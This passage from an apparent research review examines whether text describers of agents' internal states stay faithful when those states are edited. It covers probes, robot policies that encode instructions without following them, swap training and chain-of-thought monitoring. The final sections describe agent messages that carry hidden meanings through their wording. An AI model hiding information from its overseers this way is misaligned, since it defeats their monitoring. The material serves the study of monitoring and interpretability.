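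Even without language, a probe can read information from an agent's hidden state along a direction that has little effect on the agent's actions. Researchers used several probes to predict future information from the Sokoban agent's hidden state, then edited the state along the directions the probes had found. Only the edits based on the probe for the boxes' directions strongly affected the agent's actions. Edits based on the probe for the agent's own direction had a mild effect, and most others had little. A describer that relied on the directions with little effect could change its text after an edit while the agent's moves stayed the same.

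Okcu and colleagues also measured how far their language-model agent acts on what it encodes. Across 3,194 decisions in the grid with the key and the locked door, they used probes to estimate the model's belief $q$ about the state and inferred the values $V$ from its choices. The belief-action gap is the value that the chosen action $a$ loses compared with the best action for that belief:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[V(s, a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[V(s, a)\right]$$

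In one constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, 1.48 less than the 3.95 for moving up. Knowing the true state before choosing would have raised the expected value to 5.34, so $I$ is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39.

The model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better after it had reasoned, even though the beliefs had not become more accurate. The average gap between actions and estimated beliefs was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes identified the agent's exact cell in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after.

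The gap depends on the inferred values, which are uncertain. With four actions to choose from, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after. Some of the measured gap may come from errors in these values rather than from information the model failed to use.

Their swap replaced activations in only the last 12 or so tokens of the reasoning with those from another decision. It changed the action in 25.0% of cases, and in 20.8% of cases the new action matched the other decision's. Disturbance alone could explain the 25.0%, because deleting one component of a layer, which isn't aimed at any particular action, changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases. The 20.8% is better evidence that the activations carried some of the choice, because only about 8% would have matched if the changes had been spread evenly over the other three actions.

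Swapping only a small subspace of these activations never produced the intended action. However, a readout from this location could predict well how settled the choice was, rather than a fact about the grid, so the swap doesn't quite test whether the agent holds a belief it doesn't use.

Changing the written reasoning worked much better. Adding one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct switched the action to that choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly the model preferred its first choice. Adding a neutral sentence changed the action in 9.6% of cases. The activation swap may be less effective because it left all the earlier reasoning in place, which the model could still use.

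In the same study, the model's behavior often changed while its answers about the current state did not. At various points in the reasoning, the researchers asked the model six questions about that state, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The model's preferred action changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

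We should partly expect behavior to change while the description stays the same. The walls, the key and the door don't change while the model plans, so answers about them can't reveal a change of plan. For the key agent, a description that covers only where things are would have the same limitation. The overseer would also need to know where the agent plans to go.

### Robots that encode an instruction and do not follow it

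Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found a similar gap in robot policies that take written instructions. They kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. Both objects were visible and within reach. If the instruction determines the robot's choice, the robot should pick up the milk.

They tested four policies in simulation on the LIBERO-Object tasks, and two of those policies on real robots as well. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models, which map images and instructions to movements. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict future images. The table shows how often each policy clearly moved towards an object and, in brackets, how often it completed the task with that object.

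| Setting | Policy | Newly instructed object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% (11.5%) | 86.5% (69.5%) |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% (0.5%) | 96.5% (90.9%) |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% (0.0%) | 98.3% (95.0%) |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% (1.3%) | 96.3% (84.4%) |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% (5.8%) | 80.8% (74.2%) |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% (3.3%) | 94.2% (90.8%) |

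With the original instructions, all four policies had completed at least 98% of the simulated tasks in this set, but this was little evidence that they followed instructions. Jiang and colleagues explain that in many robot datasets the same scene repeatedly comes with the same target, so a policy can do well by recognizing the scene.

The policies did not ignore language completely. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate on these tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ in their goals, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%, perhaps because the scene reveals less about the task.

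Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 recovered the newly named object almost perfectly, even though the robots rarely picked it up. The probes read the activations at the instruction's words, which name the object, and this makes their accuracy less surprising. In both policies, the instruction contributed less to the choice of action than the main visual or robot-state inputs, according to an attention-based measure. For π0.5 in simulated LIBERO tasks, the instruction's share was between 25.6% and 27.9%. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this low share caused the failures.

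A describer attached to such a robot could read "milk" from the instruction's activations and write "the robot will pick up the milk" while the arm reaches for the ketchup. Its description would change almost every time the instruction changed, but would almost always be wrong about the behavior.

This applies more strongly to some policies than to others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which examined the internals of π0.5 and GR00T, also found that sensitivity to changed instructions differs between models.

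Both this study and the one by Okcu and colleagues used language-based systems. In both, the probes were best at recovering a fact stated in the prompt or instruction, whereas the key agent has to remember something it saw. Jiang and colleagues also changed the robots' input, not their latent state. The results show that a policy can encode a fact and act on something else, but not how often a Dreamer agent does so.

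They do suggest a follow-up for the key agent. If editing the key's room changes only the text, the experimenter can look for what the policy uses instead. Perhaps the key was on the left in nearly every training run with blue walls, and the policy learned to go left when it remembers blue. Editing the remembered wall color would then change which door the agent chooses. Selecting situations as described above should catch this shortcut earlier, because an agent that relies on wall color would not follow the key when the key moves and the walls stay the same.

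### Another pathway that makes up for the edit

The policy may also use the edited trace while another part of the network cancels the edit's effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this in language models. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased, which partly made up for the loss. They found this surprising because the network never experiences such damage in normal use.

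Compensation can occur without a dedicated backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that earlier researchers traced part of the compensation to normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. If an edit removes one contribution, the rescaling increases the influence of the remaining ones. A policy with normalization layers could compensate in the same way.

Suppose two pathways in the key agent's policy add to a score, which is the logarithm of the odds that the agent picks the right-hand door. In the base run each pathway contributes −2, for a total of −4, so the agent goes right 2% of the time. An edit changes the first contribution to +2. If the second stays at −2, the total is 0 and the agent goes right half the time. If the second drops to −4 in response, the total is −2 and the agent goes right 12% of the time.

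The experimenter can tell these cases apart by repeating the edit while holding the second pathway at its activity from the base run. If the share of right turns rises from 12% to 50%, the second pathway was compensating for the edit. In that case, the policy does use the trace that the describer reported, so the change in the text was not a mistake. If holding the pathway fixed makes no difference, the edited trace may have little influence on the policy, or the edit may have been too weak.

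A plain backup, by contrast, contributes the same amount before and after the edit, so freezing it changes nothing, but it can still keep the agent on its old path. The experimenter has to edit both pathways together to find one. If the agent's choice of door changes only when both are edited, each pathway carried information about which room held the key. A description based on either pathway was then accurate, but it could not predict what the agent would do after an edit to that pathway alone.

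The evidence for compensation comes mainly from deleting parts of language models, whereas an interchange intervention inserts a plausible value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each deletion as a change of a certain size, or dose, and measures how effects vary with it. For example, setting a component to zero and setting it to its average are different doses. For the key agent, the experimenter could likewise vary the dose by copying a quarter, half and then all of the difference between the two runs. If the score for the right door rises at first and then levels off while the description keeps moving towards "right", a second pathway may be compensating. The experimenter can check this by freezing that pathway at each strength.

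## Can a describer be trained to stay consistent under edits?

Some of these mismatches come from how the describer is trained. Training on captions doesn't make the describer rely on the same trace of the key as the policy does, but training on edited states could. Nobody seems to have trained a Dreamer agent's describer this way, though researchers have tried related methods on an agent without a world model, on classifiers and on language models.

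### An agent that needs its own messages

Roy and colleagues made an early attempt in 2022. They wanted causal faithfulness, which an ordinary decoder can't achieve because the agent never receives its message. The simplest repair is to take the message $z_t$, which the decoder computes from the agent's memory $m_t$, and feed it back to the agent along with the next observation $x_{t+1}$:

$$m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_t)$$

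This isn't enough either. The message comes from $m_t$, so it adds little or nothing to what the memory already holds, and the update function $f$ can learn to ignore it.

Causal self-talk makes the message necessary by taking the memory away. At some steps, the training procedure replaces the current memory with one from an earlier step $t'$ of the same episode, but keeps the current message:

$$\tilde{m}_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_{t'})$$

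If this happened to the key agent on its way to the doors, it would have a memory from before the glimpse and a message placing the key in the left room, so it could find the key only by using the message.

Roy and colleagues tried three training goals. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent carries on from the older memory and learns from the reward it earns. The policy distillation version uses recorded episodes and trains the agent to act as it would have with its real memory. Its loss compares the real policy $\pi$ with the policy after the replacement, $\tilde{\pi}$, over later steps, with weights $\gamma$:

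$$L_{PD} = \sum_{k>0} \gamma(k)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{t+k} \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}_{t+k}\big)$$

The memory reconstruction version minimizes $\lVert \tilde{m}_{t+1} - m_{t+1} \rVert^2$, the squared distance between the memory rebuilt from the message and the memory the agent would otherwise have had.

In the duck task, the agent started in a middle room surrounded by four other rooms. It could read a duck's tag only by entering the duck's room and facing it. After each attempt, it returned to the middle room and received a new instruction. The ducks' tags had a 10% chance of being shuffled before each attempt, so the agent sometimes had to revise what it remembered.

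Each message was either a list giving a room for each of the four tags or a sentence such as "The dax is in the blue room." The training labels for both came from the ducks' true positions. The experiments always reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode, which amounts to erasing it. In the reinforcement learning version, each step had a 3% chance of a reset. The key agent would therefore lose its memory at least once during the twenty steps before the doors in 46% of runs ($1 - 0.97^{20}$), so ignoring the messages would hurt its performance.

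To test causal faithfulness, Roy and colleagues erased the agent's memory at the start of an attempt, inserted a message that placed the wanted duck in a random room, and recorded whether the agent went there next. When they had only fed the decoder's messages back to the agent, it went there barely more often than chance. All three versions of causal self-talk did much better when the message listed all four tags. The effects were weaker with sentences, where reinforcement learning worked best, distillation had a moderate effect, and memory reconstruction either failed or disrupted the agent's learning. On ordinary runs, lists from plain decoders had matched the agent's next move about as well as lists from causal self-talk, so the difference showed only when messages were inserted.

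An agent could pass the test even if its messages had no influence on ordinary steps. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they had to erase the memory for an inserted message to work properly, so an agent could learn to use the message when its memory is blank and rely on the memory otherwise. Restoring various earlier memories, which they suggest for more complex environments, would make this shortcut harder to learn. They also inserted messages rather than editing the memory that produces them, so the test did not include a latent edit.

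### Training a network on swaps

Roy and colleagues compare their use of recorded episodes to interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Instead of only measuring how often swaps have the effect that a causal model predicts, this method trains the network until they do. For a base input $b$, a source input $s$, and a variable $V$ of the causal model $C$ that should sit at location $L$ in the network $N$, the loss is

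$$L_{IIT} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{Swap}(C, b, s, V),\; \text{Swap}(N, b, s, L)\big)$$

Each term in the loss compares the two outputs after the same swap. If it reaches zero on all pairs, the causal model correctly predicts the effect of every such swap.

A small example shows why correct answers aren't enough. A network should answer yes only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

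$$u_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad u_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers yes if $u_1 + u_2$ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Now suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 0), and the experimenter copies $u_1$, which should stand for the first input. The causal model predicts yes, because both inputs now count as 1. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and answers no. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, and one training update on a failed swap fixed them all. No input produces this combination of values, so training on inputs alone would never include it.

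In a larger experiment, each image contained four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The test images had certain digits in positions where they never appeared during training.

| What the network learned from | Correct answers | Swaps with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 20.6% |
| Answers, plus making each digit readable | 0% | 20.5% |
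| Answers, plus recombined images | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Answers, plus internal swaps | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Answers, plus internal swaps and readable digits | 96.0% | 96.6% |

To make digits readable, the researchers trained the network so that a simple classifier could identify each digit from its activations. In this experiment, that training didn't improve the network's answers unless they combined it with swaps. Barker and Leonetti's default translation loss trains a world model in a similar way. Captions may likewise add information that the policy doesn't use.

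Recombined images worked almost as well as internal swaps here, but recombined inputs worked less well in a task where BERT judged how the meanings of two sentences relate. Training on recombined sentences gave perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. Training with internal swaps brought answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%, but only when the swaps were in the middle or later layers.

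### Swaps and written explanations

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses swap training to explain classifiers in words. One classifier labels memes as offensive or not. Its encoder turns a meme's image and text into a vector $c$, and its final part, the head, turns $c$ into a label. The classifier stays frozen. GPT-2, a small language model, writes an explanation from a converted version of $c$. During training, another network turns GPT-2's output back into a vector, and a copy of the head has to predict the classifier's label from that vector.

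The loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{swap}} + R$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ trains GPT-2 on example explanations, and $L_{\text{label}}$ pulls the copied head's label probabilities towards the classifier's. For $L_{\text{swap}}$, the researchers swap a random 20% of the neurons in both heads and penalize any difference between the resulting labels. $R$ keeps the two heads' weights similar.

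These swaps happen inside the heads, after GPT-2 has produced its output. Training therefore never gives GPT-2 an edited $c$ or requires a different explanation for one. The swaps can improve the text only indirectly, through the copied head.

The evaluation is closer to the key agent's test. For each example, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues changed $c$ until the classifier switched labels, gave the changed vector to the explainer, and checked whether the explainer's label switched too. Their score combined the agreement between the two labels with the share of outputs that contained a usable label. The full method scored higher than versions without $L_{\text{swap}}$ and $R$ in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset.

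With one classifier on memes, the full method had a combined score of 53 out of 100, compared with 18 for GPT-2 trained only on explanations. GPT-2 alone produced usable labels for 10% of the edited vectors, with a matching score of 83 for those labels. The full method produced usable labels for 50%, with a matching score of 55. Its combined score was higher because it produced usable labels for unfamiliar vectors more often, even though those labels matched the classifier less accurately. All runs used the same random seed, so it's unclear how much these numbers would vary.

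The full method's explanations were often less similar to human ones. For example, one classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm. People had attributed this answer to dark clouds, but the full method's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think this may reveal a shortcut in the classifier. Running the classifier on a color version of the picture could test this.

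### A possible loss for the key agent's describer

Swap training could be extended to the key agent with the following loss, which is a proposal without experimental results. Training updates only the describer and leaves the agent frozen. The main difficulty is deciding which description of an edited state is correct.

Labeling every edited state with the source run's room would be a mistake. The describer would learn to report any trace that the edit changed, including one that the policy ignores. The label should depend on how the policy responds. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the right door. If the key is on the left in the base run and on the right in the source run, the edit moves the policy a fraction

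$$q = \frac{p_{\text{edit}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{base}}}$$

of the way to the source run, which we limit to between 0 and 1. The loss for the edited state $s'$ is

$$L_{\text{edit}} = -q \log D(\text{right room} \mid s') - (1-q) \log D(\text{left room} \mid s')$$

and the experimenter adds it to the ordinary caption loss on unedited states. If $p$ is 5% in the base run, 95% in the source run and 77% after the edit, $q$ is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when 80% of the descriptions name the right room. If the edit changes only an unused trace, $q$ is 0, so the describer learns to keep naming the left room. The label is rough, because a policy can switch doors abruptly once it is slightly more than 50% sure of the key's room.

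When the battery is low, the agent goes to the charger regardless of where the key is, so the denominator is close to zero and the formula can't be used. The experimenter could calculate $q$ in a matched run with a full battery and use that value for the low-battery run. Without low-battery examples, the describer could reduce its loss by predicting which door the agent will go to next instead of reporting where the key is.

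A simulator can easily produce matched runs, but a real robot can't repeat the same glimpse with the key somewhere else. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that approximate counterfactuals are enough to build robust causal explanations of language systems. It is not known whether roughly matched runs would be enough for a robot.

Language models can already be trained on the effects of internal edits. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a model is given a vector and asked how its next word would change if that vector were inserted at a certain layer and word. It must either name the new word or answer that the output would stay the same. But this model is told about the edit, whereas the key agent's describer would receive an edited state without warning.

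### Training on changed inputs

It's more common to train explanations on changes to the prompt than on edits to the latent. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and ran a language model with and without each cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the run with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the successful rewrites more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

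With gpt-oss-120b, this raised the monitoring score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The score combines how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer with how often it rules out one that didn't. On one dataset, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. For broader changes, such as asking the opposite question, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning.

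In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of prompt changes. An AI agent looked for unexpected behavior in real conversations, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behavior recurred. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

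Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer yes or no to whether a given prompt change would alter their own behavior. This improved their predictions on prompts from new sources and on planted cues, neither of which appeared in training. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of prompt changes but made strong models' predictions worse. They confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. One trained model with 8 billion parameters cited the user's stated opinion as the cause in 84% of cases where that opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of cases where it had not.

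Similarly, an overseer who can already guess the key agent's path from its history might do worse after reading a confident description of the wrong room.

The yes/no predictions may also rely on general knowledge of a model's habits. Karvonen and colleagues trained two different models on the same data about one of them. Both predicted that model's behavior about equally well, so the researchers found no sign that a model used special access to its own state. A describer could likewise learn that the key agent usually goes left in blue buildings, without ever reading which room the agent remembers.

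Changing the input is a poor way to detect this, because it changes the agent's history and every trace of the key at once. After training on recombined sentences, BERT answered perfectly but had low interchange accuracy, which shows that changed inputs need not determine where a network keeps information. Training on both changed inputs and latent edits would keep the describer accurate on natural states while teaching it which trace affects the agent's behavior.

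### A describer that recognizes edits

A describer trained on edits might learn to detect the edit itself. An edited state can contradict itself, for example when $h$ encodes the room on the right but the old $z$ still encodes the one on the left. The describer could learn to name the room in $h$ whenever the two disagree, but on ordinary runs rely on a trace in $z$ that the agent doesn't use. It would then pass every test that uses the same kind of edit.

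The experimenter can make this shortcut less useful by including edits that look just as unusual but shouldn't change the description. These edits could copy values from another run where the key is in the same room, change a different fact, or alter only a trace that the policy doesn't use. If contradictions are equally common whether $q$ is 0 or 1, detecting one doesn't help the describer choose a room.

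The test should also include kinds of edit absent from the describer's training, because a describer that relies on the shortcut could still pass on new runs with a familiar kind of edit. For example, the experimenter could train the describer on subspace swaps just before the doors, then test it on replacements of the whole memory and on swaps made ten steps earlier. If agreement between the descriptions and the behavior falls from 90% to 55%, but the policy follows the new edits as often as the old ones, the describer has probably learned something specific to the training edits.

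Existing results suggest such a drop is likely. Hase and Potts found that their training carried over to six new cues that favored an answer, but for cues that argued against one, the monitoring score rose only from 53% to 57%. They also found no transfer between cues and broader changes to the question. In a grid-navigation task, Geiger and colleagues used swaps and also made the relevant variables readable. The network produced the expected actions after 71% of swaps when the commands described objects with new color combinations, but after only 12% when the task required a new direction. Karvonen and colleagues got more encouraging results with much more varied training data, so it may help to train on many kinds of edit and withhold several others.

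### Training that changes the agent

Training can also change the agent being described. CAuSE avoids this by keeping its classifier frozen, and the proposed loss would do the same with the key agent. But causal self-talk changes how the agent updates its memory, and the default version of Barker and Leonetti's translator changes the world model. The agents in the duck experiment all earned similarly high rewards, but they may have earned them in different ways.

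This is acceptable if people will use the retrained agent and the descriptions fit that agent rather than the original. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested how accurate the training labels must be for explanations to fit the retrained model, using Qwen3-8B. At every training step, a chosen share of the new labels matched the model's current behavior and the rest were wrong. The explanations fitted the changed model better than the original when that share was at least 70%, but fitted neither well at 60% or less. The threshold may differ for other models and tasks, but the result suggests that training can still work with slightly outdated labels. If the key agent learns along with its describer, the experimenter should still recalculate $q$ regularly.

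Another option is to limit how much the agent changes. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities. The penalty kept the average divergence at 0.03, roughly the effect of storing the model's weights with 4 bits instead of 16, but it did not improve the model's predictions about itself. A penalty on outputs can't guarantee that the internal computation stays the same. The key agent could keep choosing the same doors but store the key's room in a different part of $h$, so the experimenter should search for the edit target again after training.

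### Messages with hidden meanings

If an agent has to use its own messages, training may give the words meanings that people don't know. Reinforcement learning rewards any message that helps the agent, even if a reader would misunderstand it. Suppose the key agent writes "the key is in the left room" when its battery is full and "the left room has the key" when it is low. A reader would learn where the key is, but not whether the battery is full or low. With four possible wordings, a message can carry two extra bits, enough to identify one of four rooms.

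Causal self-talk offers some protection because its training also pushes the messages towards the ducks' true positions, and its sentences follow a fixed pattern. But Roy and colleagues point out that faithful messages were also useful in their task, which may not be true in other tasks. CAuSE could have a related problem even though its classifier never receives the explanation. The copied head learns from GPT-2's scores for every possible word, so information could reach it through the scores of words that never appear in the text.

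An experimenter can check for extra meanings by paraphrasing the message before the agent receives it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their autoencoder's texts. If the key agent behaves differently after a faithful paraphrase, the original wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing messages throughout training would also make a code that depends on exact wording harder to learn.

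Rewording a message may not reveal a consistent change in meaning. The agent might learn to use "left" for the right-hand room, and a paraphrase that keeps the word "left" would preserve the error. The experimenter can detect this by inserting messages written by people and checking whether the agent follows the words' ordinary meaning, as Roy and colleagues did when they sent the agent to random rooms.
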